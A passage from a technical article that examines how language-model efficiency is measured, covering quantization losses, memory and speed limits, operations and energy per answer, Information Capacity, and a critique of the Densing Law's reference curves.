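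- The 4-bit build (17 GB) matched the original on both of those tests and also on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.
- The 2-bit build (10.7 GB) followed instructions equally well, did slightly worse on science and noticeably worse on the command-line tasks. On tasks that both models solved, it wrote about a quarter more tokens.
- The 1-bit builds scored around the level of random guessing on the science questions. The smallest, at 6.2 GB, scored below it.

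With 89 tasks and a pass rate around 70 percent, the standard error is about 5 points, so there could be a modest loss at 4 bits despite the matching scores. A large loss is unlikely, at least on shorter tasks, because PrismML's averages for the 4-bit and 16-bit builds of Qwen3.6 27B are nearly equal. Below 4 bits, scores fall in both sets of results, and how quickly they fall depends on the build. The competing 2-bit build in PrismML's comparison, which at 9.4 GB is somewhat smaller than Migdał's, lost 12 points on average.

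That loss also varied widely between tests. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, the score fell from 93.4 for the 16-bit model to 88.9 for the 9.4 GB build. It fell from 93.3 to 57.5 on a 2026 mathematics contest and from 87.8 to 56.4 on a test of competitive programming. The exam questions need short answers and the other tests need long chains of reasoning, so someone who tries such a build in a brief chat may not notice the loss. Longer reasoning hurt Migdał's 1-bit builds, because they more often kept writing until they reached the token limit and returned an empty answer.

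His smallest build, at 6.2 GB, stores about 1.8 bits per weight, slightly more than Bonsai 2, which PrismML made from the same model. Yet Bonsai 2 can't have been guessing on the science questions. They were one of three tests in its knowledge score, which averaged 84. A model that got 25 percent on them, the score expected from guessing, could have averaged at most 75, even with perfect results on the other two. Bits per weight limit what a build can store, but near that limit the conversion method matters a great deal.

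Makers of compressed models often publish a measure that is easier to compute than task scores: how often the compressed model and the original rank the same next token first. Unsloth gives about 82 percent for a 2-bit build of GLM-5.2, 76 percent for a 1-bit build, and 72 percent for the 6.2 GB build of Qwen3.8 27B, the one that did worse than guessing. These figures are hard to interpret without task scores, because choosing a different one of two good words rarely matters, while changing a digit the original was confident about can ruin an answer. *Qwen3.8-27B — FP8 block + AWQ* documents an 8-bit build that agreed with the original on 96.2 percent of 142,727 tokens. The build disagreed 23 percent of the time where the original was nearly undecided between two tokens, but only 0.8 percent of the time where the original was confident.

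People who use compressed models as coding agents report more trouble than the scores suggest. Edward Schwartz (2026), in *auto-bench*, wrote that most of the ones he tried didn't work, because they got stuck in loops or called tools with the wrong syntax. Precision is probably not the only cause. When Desigeek (2026) ran coding tests on Qwen3.6 27B, the official 8-bit version beat the 16-bit one, which is more likely to be chance or a software difference than a benefit of rounding. Another compressed checkpoint in the same study loaded normally but produced only punctuation, which is usually a sign of a mismatch between file and software.

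A good average can also hide specific weaknesses. In Bartlett's test, Bonsai 2 did as well as the 4-bit build or slightly better at choosing a tool and choosing a mode, but it got ten fewer items right in the field that depends on noticing whether a message refers back to something earlier in the conversation. Anyone who plans to use a compressed model has reason to test it on the exact task it will have to do.

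### Working memory and reading speed

Running a model takes more memory than the size of its file. The model keeps intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. For Qwen3.8 27B, Migdał measured about 2.3 GB of cache per 32,000 tokens, with the cache stored at 16 bits per number.

In PrismML's measurements, the weights of the ternary 27B model take up 7.15 GB. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache and other working memory take up slightly more than that, which brings the total to 14.7 GB. The weights are about seven times smaller than those of the 16-bit model, but the total is only four times smaller (14.7 GB against 59.3 GB). Storing the cache at 4 bits, which PrismML calls nearly lossless, reduces the total to about 10.1 GB. Desigeek had good results with an 8-bit cache after calibrating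 it on sample text, but few published tests measure how low-precision caches affect long agent tasks.

On a phone, the memory left for the cache limits how much text the model can read. Of the 6 GB or so that an iPhone app can use, the one-bit model's weights take 3.9 GB and other buffers take roughly 1.3 GB. The remaining 0.8 GB holds about 12,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache, or nearly 50,000 with a 4-bit one. PrismML advertises a context window of 262,000 tokens, but according to its page for the one-bit build, using the full window takes about 9.4 GB of memory even with a 4-bit cache. LM Studio's *Bonsai 27B*, a download page for the personal computer version, lists a minimum of 4 GB of RAM but also explains that the model needs more memory than its weights take up.

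File size also affects speed. To produce a token, a processor has to read every active weight from memory, which gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bartlett used an RTX 3090, a graphics card that can read 936 GB per second. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.8 27B takes up 17.9 GB, which limits it to 52 tokens per second on that card, and he measured 42. Bonsai 2 took up 7.2 GB in the format he used, which limits it to 130, and he measured 78. Its file was 2.5 times smaller, but it ran only 1.84 times as fast. Bartlett attributes the smaller gain in speed to unpacking ternary values into a form the card can multiply.

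Some techniques get around the limit by producing more than one token per reading of the weights. The model, or a small helper model, predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. PrismML reports that Bonsai 2.5 reaches 204 tokens per second with such a technique on an RTX 4090, although the card's bandwidth of 1,008 GB per second would allow only about 170 readings per second of the model's 5.9 GB file.

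Lower precision speeds up reading a prompt much less than writing. The processor can handle many prompt tokens in one pass over the weights, so the number of operations limits the speed, and compression doesn't change that number. Bartlett measured 1,476 prompt tokens per second for Bonsai 2 and 1,415 for the 4-bit build. On large data-centre chips, lower precision may bring little benefit even when writing. On an H100, PrismML's one-bit model wrote 105 tokens per second for a single user and the ternary model 98, although the ternary model reads nearly twice as many bytes.

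PrismML's *1-bit Bonsai 27B* reports 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and 44 on a recent laptop. Migdał's best results on science questions needed about 8,000 tokens of reasoning per question, which would take the phone about twelve minutes. A smaller file does not help if the model also generates more tokens. Cornelißen mentions a user whose laptop spent 38 minutes on a single drawing with Bonsai 2, generating about 32,000 tokens at 14.2 per second.

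### Parameters kept off the main chip

The limit above depends only on the weights a model reads for each token, so a developer can move rarely used weights to slower, cheaper storage. Lookup tables suit this well. A language model turns each token into a row of numbers, called an embedding, using a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. In Google's per-layer embeddings technique, each layer has its own table. These tables can hold a large share of the parameters, but the model reads only one row from each per token.

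Zak Killian (2026), in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*, reported an extreme case in which the developer kept the model's lookup table in 16 MB of flash memory, the slow storage that holds a device's files. The chip that ran the model costs less than ten dollars. Other tables have a row for each of many short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams, so they can be far larger. The 51 billion parameters that Alibaba left out of the advertised size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are also in a lookup table. Leaving them out makes some sense for a user who is short of fast memory, but they still take up storage and presumably contribute to the model's score.

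Mixture-of-experts models offer another opportunity, since they use only a few of their blocks for each token. Colibrì, a program by a single developer, uses this to run GLM-5.2 on a laptop with 25 GB of RAM. Bruno Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, counted the model at its 16-bit size. The version that Colibrì actually runs stores its weights at 4 bits. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* gives the breakdown:

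- The parts that run for every token take up about 9.9 GB and stay in RAM.
- The 19,456 expert blocks take up about 370 GB and stay on the solid-state drive, at roughly 19 MB each.
- For each token the model needs 8 blocks in each of 75 layers, which is 600 blocks or about 11 GB.

The 21 GB that the model uses per token is about what its 40 billion active parameters take up at 4 bits each. Colibrì keeps recently used blocks in RAM in case the next token needs them, but it still has to fetch most of the 11 GB from the drive, which is far slower than memory. The company Pinggy reports a speed of 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second in a blog post about the project. At that speed, a reply of 300 tokens would take 50 to 100 minutes, and 8,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 22 hours. A faster drive would help, but one that reads 7 GB per second would still need over 1.5 seconds per token if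 nothing were already in RAM.

Moving weights to a drive does not change the model's answers, so GLM-5.2 would earn the same score under Colibrì as any other copy with the same 4-bit weights. Its capability per gigabyte depends on whether one counts the laptop's 25 GB of RAM or the 370 GB on the drive. Counting only the RAM gives a figure about 15 times as high, but that figure is comparable with one for a model held entirely in memory only if the two models run at similar speeds. Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits fits on a 24 GB graphics card and, in Bartlett's test, generated text more than 400 times as fast.

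## Counting the operations and energy behind an answer

Parameter counts and file sizes describe a model before it has done any work. The computation behind an answer also depends on how many tokens the model processes, and two models with the same score can differ widely in that. The rule of two operations per active parameter extends to a whole answer:

operations per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

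On short texts, actual counts stay close to two operations per parameter for each token. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists 14.3 billion operations per token for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 and 144 billion for the 72-billion-parameter version. The Llama 4 models, with 17 billion active parameters, need 40.8 billion, or 2.4 per active parameter.

The estimate is too low for models that run the same weights several times for one token. Inkling 2 Mini, which the start-up Thinking Machines released in November 2026, runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* counts 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but 5.4 billion parameter uses per token, so each token takes about 10.8 billion operations instead of 6.8 billion. That is still only a fifth of what Qwen3.8 27B needs. The two models store almost the same number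 of parameters (26.4 and 27 billion), and both score 20 points on the current Artificial Analysis index.

In agent tests, nearly all the tokens a model processes are ones it reads rather than writes, because the test sends it the whole conversation so far at each step. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task on one such test, up from 14 for its predecessor, and read 15 times as many tokens. If every step adds about the same amount of text, the total rises with the square of the number of steps, so 4.6 times as many steps should mean about 21 times as many tokens read. A server can avoid most of this work by keeping the KV cache from the previous step and processing only the new tokens.

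Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tokens that Qwen3.8 27B and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 each read and wrote over a full run of the index.

| | Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 23 |
| Operations per token | 54 billion | 98 billion |
| Tokens written | 128 million | 119 million |
| Tokens read | 9.87 billion | 13 billion |
| Operations for writing | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 11.7 × 10¹⁸ |
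| Operations for reading, without a cache | 533 × 10¹⁸ | 1,274 × 10¹⁸ |

The true totals depend on how much of the input was already cached. For Qwen3.8 27B, reading takes more operations than writing unless the cache covers about 98.7 percent of the input. DeepSeek's model scored three points higher than Qwen's but used 1.7 times as many operations with a perfect cache and 2.4 times as many with no cache. The smaller Qwen model is therefore ahead by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in capability per operation, compared with about 50 in capability per parameter.

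The order is reversed for price, with Qwen3.8 27B costing twice as much per task. This is partly because DeepSeek discounts cached input more. It charges about $0.04 per million cached tokens and Alibaba about $0.10, although DeepSeek's list price for uncached input is higher.

### When the smaller model does more work

A small model saves operations only if it doesn't write too much. GLM-5.2 has 1.5 times as many active parameters as Qwen3.8 27B, so Qwen loses its advantage once it processes more than 1.5 times as many tokens. Failed attempts also use operations. Suppose a dense 27B model writes 20,000 tokens per attempt and solves half of its tasks, while a model with 40 billion active parameters writes 10,000 and solves 60 percent. Dividing the operations per attempt by the share solved gives 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per solved task for the small model and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for the large one.

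On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 uses only about 15 percent more operations per task than Qwen3.8 27B, although it has 60 times as many parameters. Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task by dividing a model's output tokens by its speed, so multiplying the published time and speed gives the tokens per task. Qwen generates about 110,000 at its highest setting, and DeepSeek about 70,000 at its second-highest. That makes 6.0 × 10¹⁵ operations for Qwen, which scores 20, and 6.9 × 10¹⁵ for DeepSeek, which scores 21.

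In other cases, the model with more parameters probably uses less computation. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash stores 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Artificial Analysis gave it 50 points, two fewer than Qwen3.8 27B got in August. Each DeepSeek token takes half as many operations as a Qwen token, so DeepSeek uses less computation unless it writes more than twice as many tokens.

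The Flash models generate a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared an earlier version with Inkling Small, another Thinking Machines model, which had the same score and nearly the same number of active parameters (12 billion, against 13 billion for V4 Flash). Inkling Small generated about 24,000 tokens per task and V4 Flash about 45,000, so V4 Flash needed about twice the operations.

### Reasoning tokens and capability per parameter

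Most of this text is reasoning. Of the 43,000 tokens that GLM-5.2 wrote per task in June, 37,000 were text that the model wrote for itself before answering. Artificial Analysis also counted the tokens behind Qwen3.8 27B's scores at each of its four effort settings:

| Setting | Score | Tokens written | Operations for writing | Points per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 37.5 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.9 |
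| Low | 16 | 77.3 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 |
| Medium | 18 | 89.3 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 |
| Highest | 20 | 128 million | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 |

From the top row to the bottom, capability per parameter doubles and capability per operation falls by 41 percent. The last step is the least productive, using 43 percent more tokens to gain two points. A score per parameter or per gigabyte therefore means little without the number of tokens used to reach it. Comparing models at different settings can also reverse their ranking. Qwen3.8 27B scores 16 at its low setting and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scores 13 without reasoning, but DeepSeek scores higher when both use their highest settings.

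A model can improve without growing but use more operations per answer. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than the equally large GLM-5.1, but it wrote 43,000 tokens per task, up from GLM-5.1's 26,000. Its score per parameter rose by 28 percent, while its score per operation fell by 23 percent.

Qwen's effort settings give a rough idea of how much a model can gain from longer reasoning alone. Going from low to highest effort increases Qwen's tokens by 66 percent and its score by a quarter. Between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, tokens increased by almost exactly as much, and the score rose by slightly more than a quarter. Longer reasoning could therefore account for most of GLM-5.2's gain. This is loose evidence, because the two comparisons use different versions of the index and because training teaches a model to use extra tokens well. GLM-5.1 might have repeated itself if it had written as much. A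 better test would compare the old and new models at the same token budget.

### Intelligence per watt

Operations are also an imperfect guide to energy. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 16 doesn't change the number of operations, but it cut the energy per query by a factor of 3 to 3.5 in tests by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (*Intelligence per Watt*, 2025). Accuracy fell by about 2.5 points each time they halved the precision.

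The group, from Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI, wanted to know how much of the work of large data-centre models could move to people's own computers. It proposed the metric

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw in watts

and measured it for more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, mainly from the Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. The chips ranged from Apple's M4 Max, found in high-end personal computers, to NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip. The million or so queries were half real ChatGPT prompts and half reasoning questions, plus about 38,000 exam questions. For the chat prompts, a local model counted as correct if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of the much larger Qwen3-235B.

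The main result, 88.7 percent, is the share of queries that at least one local model answered correctly. Reaching it in practice would require always sending each query to a model that could answer it. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered about 71 percent correctly, with 89 percent on chat and 65 percent on reasoning.

Taking the best of 20 answers also rewards luck. MMLU-Pro, one of the exam sets, has ten options per question, so if 20 programs guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 88 percent of the questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). The local models together reached about 92 percent on MMLU-Pro, so complementary skills may explain little of the improvement over the best single model's 80 percent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect when they explain why the local group beat three frontier models on most of the tests. The main study also leaves out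 long tasks, since each query is a single question and answer. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues note in *Intelligence Per Watt*, a web summary of the work, that local models trail by up to 45 points on agent tasks and long documents.

To measure progress, the group paired the best local model of each year with a leading local chip:

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Intelligence per watt | Implied power |
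|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The last column is power in watts, calculated as accuracy divided by intelligence per watt. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The first factor is the rise in accuracy from 23.2 to 71.3 percent, and the second is the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts.

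The power figures may be unreliable. In a separate comparison of chips, the same division gives about 352 watts for the M4 Max with each of four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, although the chip apparently drew 171 watts with gpt-oss-120b. The group warns that software readings of power can be off by 10 to 15 percent, far too little to explain a twofold gap. If a chip draws the same power for every model, ranking models on that chip by intelligence per watt gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

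### Energy per correct answer

Power is energy per second, so accuracy divided by power ignores how long an answer takes. A chip that takes twice as long at the same power and accuracy has the same intelligence per watt but uses twice the energy. The group therefore also reports accuracy per joule, which is accuracy divided by the average energy used per query. Its inverse is the energy used per correct answer, including the energy used on wrong ones.

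Intelligence per watt and energy per correct answer can rank the same two models differently. On the B200, Qwen3 32B has 21 percent more intelligence per watt than Qwen3 8B because it answers 69.5 percent of queries correctly, compared with 57.5 percent. But it uses 16.9 kilojoules per correct answer, compared with 11.5 for the 8B model, because it takes about 1.8 times as long per query. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that rankings hold across their metrics, but this pair is an exception.

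The group reports an 18-fold gain per joule over 16 months, with a factor of about 3 from better models and 5.9 from better chips. Chips contributed more than models to this gain because newer chips finish sooner, whereas models contributed more to the gain per watt.

The gap between local and data-centre chips also grows when measured per joule instead of per watt. When both run the same model, the B200 has 1.4 times the intelligence per watt of the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule. With Qwen3 8B, a correct answer takes 26.3 kilojoules on the M4 Max and 11.5 on the B200. SambaNova's SN40L has 6.5 to 7.4 times the accuracy per joule of the M4 Max.

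All these tests ran one query at a time, which is normal for a personal computer but not for a data centre. When the B200 handled 64 queries at once, its accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. If that gain multiplies the B200's advantage on single queries, its accuracy per joule in a data centre is roughly 20 to 40 times that of a laptop or desktop chip.

Local chips can still save energy if they run much smaller models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million queries, in which four small models on M4 Max chips took the queries they could answer and Qwen3-235B took the rest on a data-centre chip handling 16 queries at a time. A dispatcher that routed queries correctly 80 percent of the time cut energy use by 64 percent compared with sending everything to the large model. They attribute the saving to model size, since the local chips are less efficient.

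### Information Capacity

In November 2025, Yuan and colleagues at TeleAI, the AI institute of China Telecom, proposed Information Capacity, a metric based on text compression instead of test scores. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a compression program can use those probabilities to store text in fewer bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so better predictions make smaller files. Pretraining also minimises the number of bits per token. Earlier measurements linked compression to benchmark scores, although the link weakens when the text is very different from the benchmark tasks.

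The formula, with all quantities averaged per token, is

information capacity = (bits of original text − bits after compression + b) ÷ log₂(operations)

where b is a constant, set to −24 for the group's mixed collection of books, web pages, code and papers. Two models of nearly equal size show how it works:

- Qwen3 8B: (33.80 − 2.868 − 24) ÷ log₂(15.4 billion) = 6.93 ÷ 33.85 = 0.205
- Llama 3.1 8B: (32.84 − 2.822 − 24) ÷ log₂(15.3 billion) = 6.02 ÷ 33.83 = 0.178

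Yuan and colleagues tested 52 models on five collections of text and found that models from the same family had nearly the same information capacity. For Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, it ranges only from 0.203 to 0.207. This is partly because they chose b to make it so, and without b the figure falls steadily as models grow. But a single value of b worked for all the main families they studied. The underlying pattern is that each doubling of operations saves a roughly constant number of bits, about 0.18 per token in the Qwen3 family.

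The pattern lets a developer predict a large model's compression from that of a small one. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, the method predicted the compressed size for the 72-billion version with an error of 0.5 percent. For Qwen3 the errors stayed within 3 percent, or about 0.08 bits, which is nearly half the gain from doubling the operations.

Mixture-of-experts models did especially well. Qwen1.5-MoE, with 14.3 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters, compressed text slightly better than the dense 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 and used less than a fifth of the operations. Two other mixture-of-experts models, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, ranked first and second on the mixed text.

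The comparison between families depends heavily on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3.1 8B predicted each token slightly better than Qwen3 8B, but it scored lower because its tokens are shorter. Longer tokens do save work, because a model needs fewer of them for the same text. DeepSeek-V3.1's tokens hold 8 percent more text than Gemma 3's, but the formula subtracts 24 first, which magnifies the difference. If two models had those tokenizers, compressed each token to 2.85 bits and used equal numbers of operations, their information capacities would differ by 47 percent. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation above 0.98 between the metric and the amount of text per token, so the ranking is largely a ranking of tokenizers. The ranking also depends on the language of the text. Llama 3 came third of 11 families on English documents and last on Chinese web pages.

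The group tested base models, before any post-training, wherever it could. Post-training makes a model more useful but usually worse at predicting ordinary text, because the model learns to write like an assistant. ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B had an information capacity of 0.176 before post-training and 0.160 after. A ranking of base models can therefore differ from a ranking of finished products, especially if one developer's post-training is much better than another's. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, so its information capacity would probably have stayed the same or fallen. Some developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, don't release base models, so the metric can't rank their models fairly.

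### Density in operations

The researchers who proposed the Densing Law have suggested measuring density in operations instead of parameters. Their existing metric divides the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's score by the model's actual number of parameters. Using operations for both would hardly change the result for an ordinary dense model, since its operations per token are proportional to its parameters. Mixture-of-experts models would have a higher density than when all their parameters are counted, by a factor of about 19 for GLM-5.2 and 34 for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813.

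Models that reason at length would gain less, or lose, if the count covered whole answers instead of single tokens. At its highest reasoning setting, Qwen3.8 27B uses 3.4 times as many operations to write its answers as with reasoning off, and its score doubles. Its density in operations would rise only if the reference models needed more than 3.4 times as much computation for the same improvement.

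## Measuring a model against a reference curve: the Densing Law

PrismML's formula favours small files because a model's score rises far more slowly than its size. A fairer method is to compare each model with what models of its size normally achieve. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, did this with a series of reference models that they trained in one way at several sizes. For any other model, they estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, and called this number the effective parameter size. The metric is

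capability density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter size

A model of any size has a density of 1 if it does as well as a reference model with the same number of parameters. A model with a density of 2 matches a reference model with twice as many parameters. Because density is based on parameters and not gigabytes, storing a model at lower precision can't raise it.

### A simplified example

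Suppose that reference models gain 15 points on a test for every tenfold increase in size, and that the one with 1 billion parameters scores 45. The 10-billion model then scores 60 and the 100-billion model scores 75. As a formula,

score = 45 + 15 × log₁₀(size in billions)

and solving it for size gives

effective size in billions = 10^((score − 45) ÷ 15)

Three models show how the density behaves:

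- 4 billion parameters, score 60: effective size 10 billion, density 2.5
- 4 billion parameters, score 64.5: effective size 20 billion, density 5
- 40 billion parameters, score 69: effective size 40 billion, density 1

The 40-billion model has the best score and the lowest density. The two small models differ by only 4.5 points, but one is twice as dense as the other, because 15 × log₁₀(2) is about 4.5. One extra point raises density by 17 percent.

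A gain of 15 points is realistic for some models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, of 69.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 83.6 for the 70-billion version. That is 15.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

### Building the real curve

Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters. Most models this small do no better than guessing on the tests, so the group couldn't plot scores directly against size. Instead, they related size to score through the loss, a method adapted from Meta's work on Llama 3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It falls steadily as models improve, even while they still get every question wrong.

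The group measured the loss on the test questions themselves. For most tests the "answer" included the reasoning that leads to it, and since few tests come with written-out reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied it. The first step was to fit a scaling law to the results:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four letters are fitted constants. The group trained its reference models on several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of text.

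The second step links the loss to the test score through an S-shaped curve:

score = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × (loss − l))) + d

The constant d is the score of a model with no ability, c + d is the highest possible score, l is the loss at the midpoint and γ sets the steepness. The reference models were too weak to show the shape of this curve, so the group fitted it to stronger models from its own MiniCPM-3 series, including copies saved partway through training. It fitted the curve only to models with under 4 billion parameters and held out two with tens of billions as a check. The curve predicted the scores of those two models well.

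To find a model's effective size, one runs both steps backwards. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives a size:

loss = l − (1/γ) × ln(c ÷ (score − d) − 1)

effective size = ((loss − b × D₀^(−β)) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

The second formula includes the amount of training text, D₀, because a reference model's loss depends on that as well as on its size. Xiao and colleagues set D₀ to one trillion tokens for every model they assessed.

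### What the group found

The preprint covers 29 open base models released from February 2023 onwards, tested on MMLU, BBH (hard reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B and the group's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3, so the highest density rose more than 30-fold in under two years.

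Xiao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the record density over time and named the result the Densing Law:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, which means density doubles every 95 days. The preprint's summary rounds A to 0.007 and gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. The group's favourite example is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, which matched or beat the four-month-older Mistral-7B with about 35 percent of the parameters.

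The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and finds that capability density doubles about every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That rate amounts to a 170-fold increase over those 26 months.

The models with the highest scores often don't have the highest densities. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models of its time, but Xiao and colleagues found that its density was well below the record. On the simplified curve, if Llama 3 8B has a density of 1, the 70-billion-parameter model also has a density of 1.0, because its MMLU score is 14 points higher. The 405-billion-parameter model scores 87.3, which corresponds to an effective size of about 125 billion parameters and a density of 0.31.

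Xiao and colleagues explain that developers rarely have enough computation and text to train such a large model fully. Meta's figures fit this explanation. The 405-billion-parameter model was trained on about 39 tokens of text per parameter and the 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,900, because Meta deliberately trained its small models for far longer than is efficient if only training computation counts. But a model that scores 87 percent on MMLU has little room to improve on the test, which may account for part of its low density.

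The group also reports that density grew 50 percent faster after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than before it. That comparison uses MMLU alone, and the early part is weak because it is hard to measure a growth rate from models that score near chance. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists Google's PaLM 8B at 25.4 on MMLU, where guessing earns 25. The preprint leaves earlier models out of the main trend because most of them had no meaningful scores on the five tests.

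### Small errors in the score

Estimating size from a score magnifies any error in the score, and the magnification depends on how steeply the reference curve rises. Three pairs of Meta models, all tested on MMLU, show how much the steepness can vary:

| Models | Points per tenfold increase in size | Points that double the density | Effect of one extra point on density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 28.6 | 8.6 | +8% |
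| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 15.1 | 4.5 | +17% |
| Llama 3, 70B to 405B | 4.9 | 1.5 | +61% |

Ordinary differences in testing can change a model's density considerably. Xiao and colleagues took scores from the developers' own reports where they could, and developers don't all test in the same way. Meta reports that Llama 3 8B scores 69.4 on MMLU when it is given five worked examples first and 73.0 when it is given none but reasons before answering. On the 15-point curve, that 3.6-point difference would raise the density by 74 percent. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 3.9 points, enough to change the density by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Averaging over five tests reduces such errors but doesn't remove a bias that all five share.

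The doubling time in the Densing Law also depends on the steepness of the reference curve. Suppose the best models of a given size gain 30 points on a test in two years. If reference models gain 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters, those 30 points correspond to a 100-fold increase in density, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If they gain 30 points per tenfold increase, the same progress corresponds to only a tenfold increase in density, or a doubling every seven months. An error in the slope therefore changes the estimated doubling time, whereas an error that multiplied every density by the same factor would not.

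The preprint acknowledges in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. For example, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found no density trend when testing recall of obscure facts.

### Reference models much smaller than the models they judge

Sturgeon and Chan (2026) raised several objections to the Densing Law in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, their review of Li's work. One is that Xiao's group calibrated its metric with a family of tiny in-house models.

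The curve is applied far beyond the reference models used to fit it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights. The largest reference model has 0.83 billion parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Gemma-2-9B, with a density of 3, has an effective size of 27 billion parameters. Training a reference model of that size on the assumed trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about 650 times as many.

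Extending a scaling law this far can work. Meta used the same two-step method to forecast how its 405-billion-parameter model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta was predicting a score from training computation, and near the flat top of the S-curve even a large error in the loss hardly changes the score. When a model's size is estimated from its score instead, small errors in a score near the top have a large effect. If the score is 95 percent of the way from the floor to the ceiling, a one-point error changes the estimated loss about five times as much as it would at the midpoint.

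The last step magnifies the error again. If α were 0.3, reducing the part of the loss that depends on size by 10 percent would raise the effective size by 42 percent. The formula also breaks down once a model's loss falls to b × D₀^(−β), because no reference model of any size trained on a trillion tokens could match it, and the effective size becomes infinite. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can get close to that point while still far from perfect.

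In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple measured how well the two-step method extrapolates. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted several formulas to the smaller training runs, and used them to predict accuracy on twelve tests for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The two-step method, with an S-curve in the second step, was off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training operations. The two-step method sometimes fitted the smaller runs better but still predicted the larger ones less accurately, which the team attributes to errors in the first step growing in the second.

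An error of 4.7 points is enough to double or halve a density on the 15-point curve. Xiao's curve may be more accurate than Apple's, because Xiao's group fitted the second step to stronger models and checked it on larger ones. But that check covers only the link from loss to score, so the link from size to loss still rests on the six small models. The direct formula wouldn't have helped, because it needs models that score above chance.

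MiniCPM-3-4B is another check, because the group trained its reference models on the same text and fitted the S-curve to models from the same series. According to Tsinghua University's account of the theory, fully trained models of different sizes should have the same density if their developers made them in the same way. MiniCPM-3-4B should therefore have a density near 1, but its density was about 3. The developers may have trained it on more than a trillion tokens or improved it in other ways. The extrapolated curve could also be about seven points too low at that size, which would give the same result.

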